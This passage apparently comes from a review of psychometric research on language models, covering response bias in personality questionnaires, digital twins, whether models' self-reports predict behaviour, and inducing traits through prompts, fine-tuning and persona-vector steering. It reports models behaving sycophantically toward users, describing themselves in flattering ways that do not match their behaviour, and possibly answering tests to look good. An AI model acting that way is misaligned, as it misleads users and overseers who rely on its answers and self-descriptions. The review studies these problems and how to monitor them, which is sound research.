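| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

Like model A, five models each gave the same answer to all 300 statements. Leaving them out weakens the correlations but doesn't change their direction. Negation doesn't explain the result either, because the correlations barely changed when the researchers kept only reverse-keyed items without words like "not".

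If we ignore noise, bias's share of the variance between respondents is (1 + correlation) / 2. For neuroticism, this share is (1 + 0.68) / 2 = 84 per cent in models and (1 − 0.82) / 2 = 9 per cent in people. Across the five traits, it is 81–90 per cent in models and 9–16 per cent in people. Without the five constant responders, the range for models would be about 78–87 per cent.

These percentages describe differences between models, so they don't mean that bias accounts for over 80 per cent of what any one model answers. Bias could account for most of these differences even if every model really was agreeable, as long as they were all equally agreeable.

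Meyer and colleagues partly answer this, since their models' estimated traits clustered near the midpoint. But they asked one question per conversation, which is also how Salecha and colleagues got GPT-4's most neutral scores. Including more items in each prompt might have produced a more distinctive shared character.

Among the open-source models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, bigger models were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased. Their typical bias matched the median person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large for openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues also compare the models with the average of all the people, which makes the models look worse. That comparison seems unfair, because averaging thousands of people cancels out individual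 biases that run in opposite directions.

The correlations between F and R were still positive in the ten proprietary models but weaker than in the open-source models, though the researchers acknowledge that ten models are too few for firm conclusions. The 81–90 per cent figure therefore mainly describes small and medium-sized open-source models and may not hold for the chatbots most people use.

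### High alpha from pure bias

Meyer and colleagues introduce the term "response orthogonality" for the proportion of items on which the trait and the response bias favour opposite answers. In a questionnaire, these are the reverse-keyed items. The idea also applies to behavioural tasks. If the riskier gamble in each pair on a risk-taking test is always option B, a model that tends to choose B will appear risk-seeking. Swapping the labels on half the problems prevents this bias from affecting the score.

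The full analysis covers 29 instruments: the five IPIP-NEO scales and 24 measures of risk-taking. Instruments with a larger share of reverse-keyed items tended to have items that correlated less strongly with one another. The correlation between these two properties was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a group of models differ only in their tendency to favour one end of the response scale, and their raw answers to any two of ten items correlate at 0.5. If all ten items are forward-keyed, alpha is 0.91, and most researchers would call the scale highly reliable. If five are reverse-keyed, the same models with the same bias produce an alpha of −1.11, because flipping those five answers makes the two halves of the scale cancel out.

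The real data followed this pattern. Alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items. On balanced instruments it fell to zero or below, reaching −0.52 on one behavioural task. The pattern held when the researchers showed models the earlier questions, reversed the order of the options or read the answers from the models' probabilities.

The cause of the bias is unclear. Sühr and colleagues suspected that post-training had rewarded their three models for agreeing with people. But in the larger sample, some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, which a general habit of agreeing can't explain. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale for half the items as a possible remedy, but nobody has tested this.

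### Flattering answers survive a balanced test

Reverse-keyed items don't remove social desirability. A model that has learned to give answers that make it look conscientious will agree that it does chores right away and deny that it leaves a mess. In Meyer and colleagues' equation, these consistently flattering answers raise the trait estimate and leave the bias at zero.

The BFI scores in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* illustrate the difference:

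| Trait | GPT-5, average of 20 runs | People |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 2.11 | 3.04 |

A general tendency to agree would raise both conscientiousness and neuroticism scores, because agreeing with most of the items on either BFI scale raises the score. GPT-5 instead scored about 1.6 human standard deviations above the human average on conscientiousness and about 1.1 below it on neuroticism. A bias toward agreeing or disagreeing may explain why models differ from one another, but it can't explain this profile. Post-training may have given GPT-5 a calm and diligent manner, or the model may have learned which answers look good on a personality test. The scores alone don't distinguish these possibilities.

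Making the respondent choose between equally flattering statements can reduce the influence of desirability. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) describes such a test, in which an optimisation program picks 30 pairs from a pool of 100 IPIP statements. Each trait appears 12 times, and the two statements in each pair concern different traits but are as close as possible in desirability, as rated by language models. A respondent who wants to look good therefore gains little from choosing one over the other. But each choice mainly shows which of two traits is stronger, so this kind of test gives less direct information about the overall level of each.

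### Characters are not models

Meyer and colleagues want researchers to re-examine published personality profiles of language models, including those reported by Serapio-García and colleagues. The criticism applies less to that study than it might seem. Both teams used the IPIP-NEO, whose keying is nearly balanced, so directional bias alone would have given an alpha around or below zero. The better models in Serapio-García and colleagues' study reached alphas in the 0.90s.

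The two results are compatible because the respondents were different. Serapio-García and colleagues compared 1,250 versions of one model, each with its own prompt, whereas Meyer and colleagues compared 56 models in their default state. A questionnaire can distinguish the characters that one model plays even if it can't distinguish the default personalities of two models.

The relevant comparison depends on how the questionnaire is used. A game designer who wants one model to play a shy villager and a boastful knight can use it to check that the prompts work. A company choosing between two chatbots needs to measure differences between models, and bias dominated those differences. The company would do better to use a balanced questionnaire and report the bias alongside each score.

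### Where digital twins match people

A digital twin is a language model prompted with information about a real person so that it answers as that person would. Researchers can therefore check whether a questionnaire works the same way for twins and their human counterparts. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) ran this check for the Big Five with four recent models: DeepSeek V4-Flash, Qwen 3.5 Plus, Gemma-4-31B-it and gpt-oss-120b.

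Zhang and Ma treated each questionnaire as a network in which the items are points and the links show how strongly two items correlate once the other items are taken into account. Configural invariance means that the items fall into the same clusters for twins and people. Metric invariance adds that each item's links to the rest of its cluster are equally strong in both groups. They did not test scalar invariance, which is required for comparing the groups' averages. They expected that test to fail simply because the twins' answers varied much less than people's.

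In the first study, twins of participants in a large American survey answered the 44-item BFI. The researchers tried seven sets of background information, ranging from demographics alone to nearly all of the person's survey answers.

| Model | Conditions with the expected five clusters |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 7 of 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 of 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 3 of 7 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 1 of 7 |

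In most of the other cases, the clusters matched after the researchers removed some items. This is better than the early results of Sühr and colleagues, and shows that a model playing many people can reproduce the human five-trait structure. However, no comparison reached metric invariance, which requires each item to be linked to its trait equally strongly in twins and people. The strength of the link differed significantly for more than half the items and was often greater in the twins. These differences recurred most in neuroticism and openness. A twin and a person can therefore have the same openness score even though the items combine differently to produce it.

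The second study used a 60-item questionnaire and 702 participants in a survey about the COVID-19 pandemic. The participants' answers did not form five clean clusters, so they were a weak standard for comparison. Every comparison reached partial configural invariance except the one for gpt-oss-120b with the fullest background information, where the researchers had to drop the entire agreeableness scale. Metric invariance also held in part, because fewer than half the items differed in how strongly they were linked to their traits.

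More information about a person helped, but only if it was relevant. Twins that received the answers most closely related to the Big Five did nearly as well as twins that received everything, while twins that received only demographics did poorly. Even the better twins predicted the shape of one person's profile more accurately than how people differ on a particular item. Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026), in *Large language models as psychometric laboratories*, likewise argue that simulated answers must reproduce human variability and the relations between traits, not just plausible scores.

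Zhang and Ma also tried to correct the twins' answers using a sample of real answers. Adjusting each item for its average error largely removed the differences in mean trait scores but hardly improved the correlations between twins and people on individual items. A corrected group of twins can therefore match people's average extraversion without showing which people are more extraverted.

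## Does a model's description of itself predict what it does?

A personality questionnaire takes minutes to run, whereas observing a chatbot in thousands of conversations is slow and expensive. Developers could use the questionnaire as a shortcut, but only if its scores predict behaviour. If models that describe themselves as honest mislead people as often as other models do, their self-descriptions are useless as a safety check, even if the scores are consistent. Similarly, developers gain little from training that raises a model's agreeableness score if the model still responds to users as it did before.

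In the studies so far, models' self-reports have mostly predicted their behaviour poorly. The links were strongest when a model answered the questionnaire and did the task in the same conversation, where the questionnaire may have worked like an instruction.

### How well do people's answers predict their behaviour?

People's self-reports are also imperfect predictors of what they do. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) takes two yardsticks from earlier research on people. A broad trait such as extraversion rarely correlates above about 0.20 with one specific behaviour, while a stated intention to do something correlates at about 0.47 with doing it. The trait therefore rarely explains more than about 4 per cent of the variance in the behaviour, and the intention explains about 22 per cent.

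The low figure for traits is not surprising. Whether an extravert talks to a stranger on a particular train also depends on her mood, the stranger and whether she has a good book. These influences partly cancel out over many occasions. If a trait correlates at r with each of k behaviours, and the behaviours correlate at c with one another, the trait's correlation with their average is

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

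With r = 0.20, c = 0.10 and 20 behaviours, this comes to 0.53. To test a model's self-report fairly, researchers should therefore either average over many behaviours or ask about the specific behaviour they will observe.

### The Big Five and four behavioural tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation to 12 models that had been through post-training. Six were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the other six included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models also did four tasks adapted from psychology:

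- **Risk-taking.** The model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.
- **Implicit bias.** The model matches words for two social groups, such as typically White and typically Black names, with words such as "good" and "bad".
- **Honesty.** The model answers factual questions and rates its confidence, then rates it again on review. The researchers compare the first rating with the model's accuracy and the two ratings with each other.
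- **Sycophancy.** The model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's conflicting opinion. The score is how often it switches to the user's side.

Research on people suggests a direction for most of the links between traits and tasks. For instance, people with more self-regulation tend to take fewer risks. In the models, about 24 per cent of the links were statistically significant, and only 52 per cent of those ran in the human direction, where chance would give 50 per cent. Some large models did better. Across all links, significant or not, the share in the human direction was 64 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for Qwen3 235B, though only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance.

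This part of the study is a weaker test than it looks. Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, over 27 runs that differed only in temperature, random draw and choice of three default system prompts. These runs are close to repeated measurements of a single respondent. The respondent's scores vary mostly by chance, so they can't correlate much with its behaviour, even if the trait causes that behaviour. In the later study, by largely the same team, Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the same settings in a new conversation and found that the two sets of openness scores correlated at only 0.01, which suggests that this is a real problem.

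The persona experiment avoids this objection, because it creates respondents who should differ. Han and colleagues prompted the models to be agreeable, then tried to tell from either the questionnaire or the behaviour whether a run had used the agreeable prompt. The odds that it had were about 50 times as high when self-reported agreeableness was one standard deviation higher, but only 1.03 times as high for the same increase in sycophancy. Across the three styles of prompt they tried, that increase in sycophancy multiplied the odds by at most about 1.4. Prompts for high self-regulation likewise raised self-reported self-regulation but had no significant effect on risk-taking.

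The prompts changed the models' descriptions of themselves far more than their choices. However, the experiment covered only two pairs of trait and behaviour. A model could also play a warm and considerate character without giving up its view on a moral dilemma.

### A questionnaire written for chatbots

The Big Five may be the wrong vocabulary for describing how chatbots differ. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this with 300 items about chatbot behaviors, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Of these, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." The other 60 each described a situation and offered four possible responses.

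He gave every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation, to 25 models from 17 developers. They included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Factor analysis of the 240 statements produced five scales, which together kept 100 of them:

- responsiveness, which means adapting to the user;
- deference, which means keeping to the request and withholding judgement;
- guardedness, which means caution and refusal;
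- boldness, which means original and opinionated answers;
- verbosity, which means unrequested background, disclaimers and offers of help.

Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for every scale. Contreras calculated it across the 25 models, so it reflects differences between models rather than between characters that one model plays.

To observe behaviour, he wrote 20 everyday requests and collected five responses to each from all 25 models, for a total of 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people gave 906 ratings of 300 of these responses. They rated each response on one statement per scale, such as whether the AI "held back from fully engaging with what was asked" for guardedness. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the full set of responses on the same statements, though none scored models from its own developer.

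The table gives the correlations across the 25 models. The last column is the highest correlation with human ratings one could expect, given how noisy the ratings were.

| Scale | Self-report and humans | Self-report and AI judges | Humans and AI judges | Ceiling for self-report and humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
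| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

Humans and AI judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, so the models differed in ways that observers could see. The models' descriptions of themselves hardly matched those differences. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

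### Why noisy ratings limit the correlation

The ceilings follow from classical test theory. Suppose a questionnaire perfectly measured T, the true score behind a model's average human rating Y. Its correlation with the ratings would still fall short of 1, because random error makes the ratings vary more without making them vary together with T. The correlation would be

standard deviation of T / standard deviation of Y

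This ratio is the square root of the ratings' reliability. The human ratings of verbosity had a reliability of 0.31, so the ratio is 0.56. Error in the questionnaire lowered the ceiling only slightly further, because the models' scores were almost the same in both halves of the 30 runs.

Contreras estimated the reliability by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings in half at random and correlating the two sets of averages. He then corrected for the fact that half the ratings are noisier than all of them:

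reliability = 2 × correlation between halves / (1 + correlation between halves)

A reliability of 0.31 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.18 between the halves. The typical model had 37 ratings from different people judging responses to different requests.

Verbosity's correlation of 0.40 is therefore much better than it looks, at about 71 per cent of its ceiling. When Contreras analysed the 20 requests separately, the correlation was positive for 13 of them. The self-reports may have done better here because unrequested disclaimers and offers of help are easy to notice. Self-reported verbosity did not predict the number of words in the responses, with a correlation of only 0.12.

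The correlation of 0.40 for verbosity is still uncertain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, which includes zero and extends above the ceiling. Contreras calculates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

Noise in the human ratings is a poor explanation for the guardedness result. Those ratings were the most reliable of the five, with a ceiling of 0.78, yet the correlation was slightly negative. But a model's willingness to discuss risky topics may hardly show when the user wants a restaurant recommendation, and only four of the 20 requests were meant to bring out caution. On those four, the correlation was 0.35, with an interval that just included zero.

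### Is the problem self-report or this questionnaire?

Contreras concludes that the gap is a property of self-report, since human vocabulary can no longer explain it. His scoring key may be another cause. Disagreeing with any item raises the score on the responsiveness and deference scales, while agreeing with any item raises it on the guardedness and boldness scales. A model can therefore raise its responsiveness score by denying both that it follows instructions exactly and that it treats them as a mere starting point, although the two statements are nearly opposites.

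Scales like these can have a high alpha through response bias alone. Contreras acknowledges that a tendency to agree may have inflated his alphas, but this also affects his conclusion, because scores that partly measure how readily each model agrees with statements would fail to predict behaviour even if a better questionnaire could predict it.

The 60 items about specific situations also cast doubt on the scores. They covered the same kinds of behaviour as the 240 statements, but the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated (average correlation −0.07). At least one format must therefore measure those tendencies poorly, though the study can't establish which. The results show that a self-report can have chatbot-specific wording and a high alpha and still fail to predict behaviour.

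### Can AI judges validate AI self-reports?

Because human raters are expensive, researchers increasingly use language models to judge other models' responses. Self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings, so using AI judges alone would have made the questionnaire look successful. Differences in length, formatting and exclamation marks did not explain the correlation with the AI judges' ratings. Contreras suggests that post-training may have taught the judges and the tested models similar standards for how a helpful assistant sounds.

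The evidence for such a shared idea is only suggestive. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but would not have been after a correction for testing five scales. The comparison also favours the judges because they rated all 2,500 responses, which makes their averages less noisy than the human ones.

Contreras also ran a check that allows for the noise. If a single quality explains all the agreement among the self-reports, the judges and the humans, and their scores correlate with it at a, b and c, then the correlations between them are ab, bc and ac. The product of the first two is ab²c, which can't exceed ac because b² is at most 1. The correlation between self-reports and humans should therefore be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed correlation is 0.18, but with 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance. The shortfall was statistically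 significant in an earlier version of the analysis, before Contreras corrected a mistake in how he scored some of the items.

The AI judges had a clearer bias on verbosity. Their ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in a response, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings, so they seem to have treated verbosity as nearly the same thing as length. Agreement among several judges would not reveal a bias they all share. Researchers who want to check self-reports with AI judges should first compare the judges' ratings with people's, separately for each trait.

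### Asking about a specific intention

Research on people suggests measuring intentions instead of broad traits. In the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991, behaviour follows mainly from the intention to perform it. That intention depends on the person's attitude to the behaviour, the social pressure they perceive (the "subjective norm") and how much control they think they have over it. Questionnaires based on the theory specify the behaviour's target, action, context and time. For example, a researcher would ask whether someone intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular game, instead of whether they are cautious.

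Kocielnik and colleagues compared this approach with the Big Five in 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B, on the same four kinds of task that Han and colleagues used. They asked each model about two policies per task. For sycophancy, the policies were to rely on one's own judgement and to defer when uncertain. They then scored how closely the model's behaviour matched each policy. They gave the questionnaire and the task sometimes in the same conversation and sometimes in separate ones.

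| Task | Self-report used | One conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Within one conversation, the average correlation between self-description and behaviour for honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking was 0.40, close to the human figure of 0.47. For the best Big Five trait on each of these tasks, it was only 0.06 or 0.07. But the Big Five scores varied mostly by chance, as in the study by Han and colleagues, whereas each model answered the other questionnaire about two different policies. The comparison therefore shows that questions about a policy can detect differences between policies, but it is weaker evidence on whether a model's lasting traits affect its behaviour.

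### When the questionnaire becomes part of the prompt

If a model rates its own independent judgement highly on a questionnaire, those ratings become part of the text it continues from in the same conversation. Independent behaviour is then a natural continuation, whether or not the model would behave that way without the questionnaire. People can also remember their answers, but they had habits and opinions before they saw the questionnaire.

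The sycophancy rates in the experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues show how strong this effect can be:

| What came before the task in the same conversation | Share of answers changed to match the user |
|---|---|
| No questionnaire | 55% |
| Questions about deferring when uncertain | 43% |
| A Big Five questionnaire | 17% |
| Questions about relying on one's own judgement | About 0% |

Even the Big Five questionnaire, which doesn't mention the task, made the models much less sycophantic. It also made them bolder in the card game, where they turned over 13.2 cards on average instead of 8.9. A safety team that gave the questionnaire first and tested for sycophancy in the same conversation would seriously underestimate it, so the behavioural test should be in a fresh conversation.

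The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the model's answers. Researchers could separate them by replacing the recorded answers with their opposites before the task begins. If the model's behaviour changed to match the new answers, the model would be following its own earlier answers. If it didn't, the wording of the questions would be enough to explain the effect.

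### Which links survived in separate conversations?

The correlation for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. The two honesty policies were to give well-calibrated confidence ratings and to keep them stable. The remaining correlation came mainly from three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B, whose correlations were between 0.86 and 0.97. Seven of the other eight had correlations of 0.15 or less, so the average of 0.53 is a poor guide to any particular model.

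The link for implicit bias also survived, but it was negative. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people whose efforts to suppress a bias backfire. A simpler explanation starts from the fact that the models made strongly stereotyped associations whatever the questionnaire asked. If they also endorsed unbiased sorting more than quick, intuitive sorting, as safety training would lead us to expect, then their behaviour least fitted the policy they endorsed most. That alone would produce a negative correlation, even if trying to be unbiased did not make any model more biased. When the researchers instead compared how the raw bias scores changed between the two policies, the correlation was weakly positive, at 0.16. In both analyses, a model's stated intention to be unbiased was no evidence that it would behave that way.

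For sycophancy, the link between self-report and behaviour disappeared in separate conversations. The models gave fairly similar self-reports, but their behaviour no longer followed the policy in the questionnaire. For risk-taking, the link was weak in both settings. With all four tasks combined, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation.

Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models 30 different personas, which might have kept their character stable across conversations. The self-reports did become more consistent, with the correlation between openness scores from different conversations rising from 0.01 to 0.61. But the link between self-reports and behaviour did not recover. The correlation was 0.09 for sycophancy, and for honesty it fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

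### What depends on the construct, the context and self-report itself?

Much of the apparent disagreement between the studies comes from whether the questionnaire and the behaviour shared a conversation. Contreras gave every item in its own conversation and collected the behaviour separately, so the questionnaire could not influence the behaviour. His average of 0.09 should therefore be compared with Kocielnik and colleagues' results for separate conversations, not with their 0.40. Both studies found that, in separate conversations, most self-reports had little positive relation to behaviour.

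The choice of construct matters too, though its effect is harder to isolate. Within one conversation, questions about a specific intention predicted behavior clearly better than the Big Five did, but they also mention the policy directly, so they may just be better prompts. In separate conversations, their advantage was clear only for honesty. Contreras's items are more relevant to chatbots than the Big Five, but most describe general habits rather than an intention to do one thing in one situation. His results therefore don't rule out that more specific questions would work.

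Some of the mismatch between a model's self-description and its behavior remains after accounting for context and construct, and it may reflect a limit of self-report itself. The best evidence for such a limit comes from the two persona experiments, in which a prompt changed the model's self-description without a matching change in its choices. Yet prompted traits appeared in the social media posts that Serapio-García and colleagues had models write. This may be because a persona changes how a model writes, including how it writes about itself, more than what it decides. The partial success of verbosity fits this explanation, because verbosity is a matter of style.

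The studies also compare different things. Han and colleagues and Kocielnik and colleagues mostly looked at variation within each model, but someone choosing between two chatbots needs to know whether the scores predict differences between models. Across the 11 models of Kocielnik and colleagues, those with higher average neuroticism took fewer risks, as expected. But this was one of eight pairs of trait and task, and another significant result was the opposite of what was expected. Such findings may not hold up in a larger sample, because 11 or even 25 models is a small number and several come from the same developers.

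Nobody has yet run the test that would settle, for a safety team, whether a model's description of itself predicts what it does. Researchers would need to use balanced scales to ask at least 50 models about specific intentions in everyday situations, observe the models' behaviour in separate conversations, and have people rate that behaviour.

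## Can a chosen personality be built into a model?

Developers can easily change how a model scores on a personality questionnaire. They can describe a character in the prompt, train the model on dialogues that express the trait, or adjust the numbers inside the model while it writes. It is harder to show that the model also behaves differently, and when it does, the chosen trait may bring unwanted changes. In the best-studied case, models trained to sound warm made more factual mistakes and agreed more often with users who were wrong.

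### Describing the trait in a prompt

Prompting takes the least work because it leaves the model unchanged. An early example comes from Guangyuan Jiang and colleagues, who in 2022 introduced the Machine Personality Inventory, a set of Big Five statements turned into multiple-choice questions for language models. To induce a trait, they started with its name, expanded it into a list of adjectives, and had a language model turn the list into a short description of a character.

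Many prompts of this kind treat a trait as either high or low, whereas people vary by degrees. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Designing AI-Agents with Personalities*, tried to capture these degrees by putting a person's questionnaire answers into the prompt. In the first of three studies, they used an OpenAI model that converts text into lists of numbers to measure how similar in meaning the items of different Big Five questionnaires are. "Is outgoing, sociable" had a similarity of 0.65 to "Extraverted", but only 0.33 to an item about having original ideas. A model can therefore infer much about a person's answers to one questionnaire from their answers to another, just by using what the words mean.

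The second study used data from 438 people who had taken both the 60-item BFI-2 and the Mini-Markers, a list of 40 adjectives to rate. For each person, the researchers gave a model that person's BFI-2 results and asked it to fill in the Mini-Markers in character. They tried four prompts:

- a statement of whether the person was high or low on each trait;
- the same statement with a few descriptive adjectives;
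- all 60 BFI-2 statements with the person's ratings as numbers;
- all 60 ratings turned into sentences, such as "I am very outgoing, sociable."

They ran these prompts on five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. With the high-or-low prompts, the newer models produced caricatures. GPT-4o's ratings of any two neuroticism adjectives correlated at 0.96 or more, compared with 0.20 to 0.76 in people, because a character described as neurotic was envious, moody and touchy all at once. The scale's reliability was 0.99, but only because the characters were unrealistically uniform.

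The high-or-low prompts also used a poorly placed cut-off. Huang and colleagues counted anyone averaging above 2.5 on a trait as high, although the midpoint of the scale is 3. Most people rate themselves as fairly agreeable, so this rule labels nearly everyone high in agreeableness. A cut-off at the average score would have preserved more of the differences between people.

### From questionnaire answers to decisions

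In the third study, 276 students at a Canadian university took the BFI-2 and responded to ten short stories. Five were about risks, such as starting a business or confessing romantic feelings to a friend. The other five involved a conflict between following a rule and sympathy for someone, such as a friend who cheats in a quiz. The models responded to the same stories in the character of each student, rating their decisions from 1 to 10.

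The table compares people with GPT-4o. The first row, from the second study, is the average correlation between BFI-2 and Mini-Markers scores. The other rows, from the third study, show how strongly a trait predicted decisions after controlling for the other four traits.

| | People | High or low | Ratings as numbers | Ratings as sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between questionnaires | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
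| Extraversion and risk-taking | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Neuroticism and risk-taking | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.13 | −0.41 |
| Conscientiousness and rule-following | 0.21 | 0.35 | −0.13 | 0.57 |
| Neuroticism and rule-following | −0.15 | −0.25 | 0.22 | −0.31 |

The prompt with numbers did best on the questionnaire and worst on the decisions, where two of the four links ran in the wrong direction. A researcher who checked only the questionnaire would have chosen the wrong prompt. Huang and colleagues suggest that, with numbers, the model has to work out what each rating means before it can apply it to a decision.

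They recommend the prompt with sentences, which reproduced the direction of the human links most consistently across the models. But it made the links far too strong. If the traits were unrelated to each other, a coefficient of 0.81 would mean that extraversion explained about 66 per cent of the variance in GPT-4o's risk-taking, compared with about 6 per cent in people. For GPT-4o, the crude high-or-low prompt came closer to the human values on all four links, perhaps because discarding so much information about each person limits how strong the links can become.

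The prompts also had a limited effect on the average answer. When the story was about a friend cheating, the four newer models favoured the rules by 2.6 to 4.3 points more than the students did, even with the prompt that used sentences. Huang and colleagues attribute this to safety training. Prompted characters can therefore differ from one another, but post-training largely fixes their average answer.

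These decisions are still only statements about what a character would do. In an experiment by Han and colleagues, giving a model an agreeable persona strongly changed how it described itself but hardly affected how often it gave in to a user.

### Training on example dialogues

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, object to prompts such as "You are the life of the party" because they make little sense for a system that doesn't attend parties, and because they often borrow their wording from the questionnaires that researchers then use to test the models. They wanted models to learn instead from how people with different personalities write.

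Their raw material was 846,304 Facebook posts, each labelled with its author's Big Five scores. They trained five copies of a small Llama 3 model on the posts, one for each trait, to write like someone high or low on it. These "expert" models then influenced the dialogue in 10,000 everyday scenes. A model's probabilities for the next token come from numerical scores, one for each possible token. Li and colleagues added the expert's scores to those of an ordinary model:

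combined score = ordinary score + γ × expert score

where γ sets the strength of the expert's influence. Suppose the ordinary model finds "Wonderful" and "Okay" equally likely, but the extraversion expert scores "Wonderful" 2 points higher. With γ at 0.5, "Wonderful" gains an advantage of 1 point and its probability rises from 50 to about 73 per cent.

Each scene got ten replies, one each for a high and a low level of the five traits, for a total of 100,000 dialogues. Li and colleagues trained two sizes of Llama 3 on these dialogues in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the replies with the desired trait. In direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of replies to the same remark to make the desired reply more likely than its opposite.

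They report that training induces traits more strongly than prompting, but its advantage over a prompt that described the trait was small. When the larger model was supposed to be high on a trait, it averaged 5.0 out of 5 on the BFI with this prompt, after fine-tuning and after preference training. When it was supposed to be low, it averaged 1.6 with the prompt, 1.3 after fine-tuning and 1.4 after preference training. A prompt with ten example dialogues was less effective, with averages of 4.1 for high and 2.2 for low. The trained models also received an instruction naming the trait and its level, so the comparison is between a prompt alone and a prompt plus training. An average of 5.0 means giving the most extreme answer to practically every question, which few people do. A better argument for training is that the correlations within the fine-tuned models' questionnaire answers were closer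 to those in people.

Training did affect more than the questionnaire. These are the larger model's scores on two sets of mathematics problems, where it averaged 59.8 per cent without any assigned personality:

| Method | High neuroticism | Low neuroticism |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 29.1% | 61.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.4% | 65.3% |
| Preference training | 22.1% | 62.5% |

Li and colleagues point out that neuroticism also goes with poorer reasoning in people. But the same trait lowered the model's score by about 40 points with one training method and 6 with the other, so the effect can't come from the trait alone. A model playing an anxious character may give up on a problem, or give a wrong answer that such a character would plausibly give. A personality can therefore damage skills that seem unrelated to it, and the damage depends on how the developer induces it.

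### Adjusting the model's internal state

The third method works on activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. We can think of the numbers at each layer of the network as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are directions in this space that correspond to traits such as sycophancy.

To find the direction, researchers need only a description of the trait in ordinary language. From this, a language model writes instructions that bring out the trait and others that suppress it. The model under study answers the same questions under both sets of instructions while the researchers record its activations. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the persona vector is the difference between the averages of the two groups:

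v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

To steer the model, the researchers add a multiple of the vector to its activations h as it writes:

new h = h + α × v

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. Suppose a model has only two activations, which average (4, 1) in sycophantic answers and (1, 1) in independent ones, so v is (3, 0). If the current state is (2, 5) and α is −0.5, the new state is (0.5, 5). Only the first activation changes, and it moves away from the sycophantic average.

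Researchers can also monitor the model without changing it, by measuring how far its state lies along the direction of v. In the example, the state (2, 5) has a position of 2, between the averages of 1 for independent answers and 4 for sycophantic ones. A developer could compare this position before and after further training to detect an unwanted change in character. The textbook suggests that steering with a negative α could then correct it.

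Researchers later applied the method to the Big Five. They extracted ten vectors, one for each end of each trait, and found that they could add and subtract them to produce combinations. The textbook presents this as a way to finely control several traits at once. Huang and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that such methods still offer little control over how a trait is expressed and require expertise and computing power that many researchers lack. Steering also requires access to a model's activations, which outsiders don't have for most commercial chatbots.

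Steering changes the computation behind every word, so it may affect more than questionnaire answers. But the vector captures every average difference between the two groups of answers. If the sycophantic answers are also longer and more cheerful, adding the vector may make the model's answers longer and more cheerful too. To show that a vector controls sycophancy in particular, researchers would have to test whether steering changes how often the model accepts a user's false claim without changing its other behaviour or its accuracy.

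### When the score becomes the target

Training a model to have a trait can break the link between its questionnaire answers and the trait itself. The obvious way to check whether the training worked, giving the model a questionnaire, may therefore be unreliable.

Suppose half of a group of models are considerate to users. Of these, 90 per cent get a high agreeableness score, compared with 20 per cent of the inconsiderate ones. Among models with high scores, the considerate share is

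0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 82%

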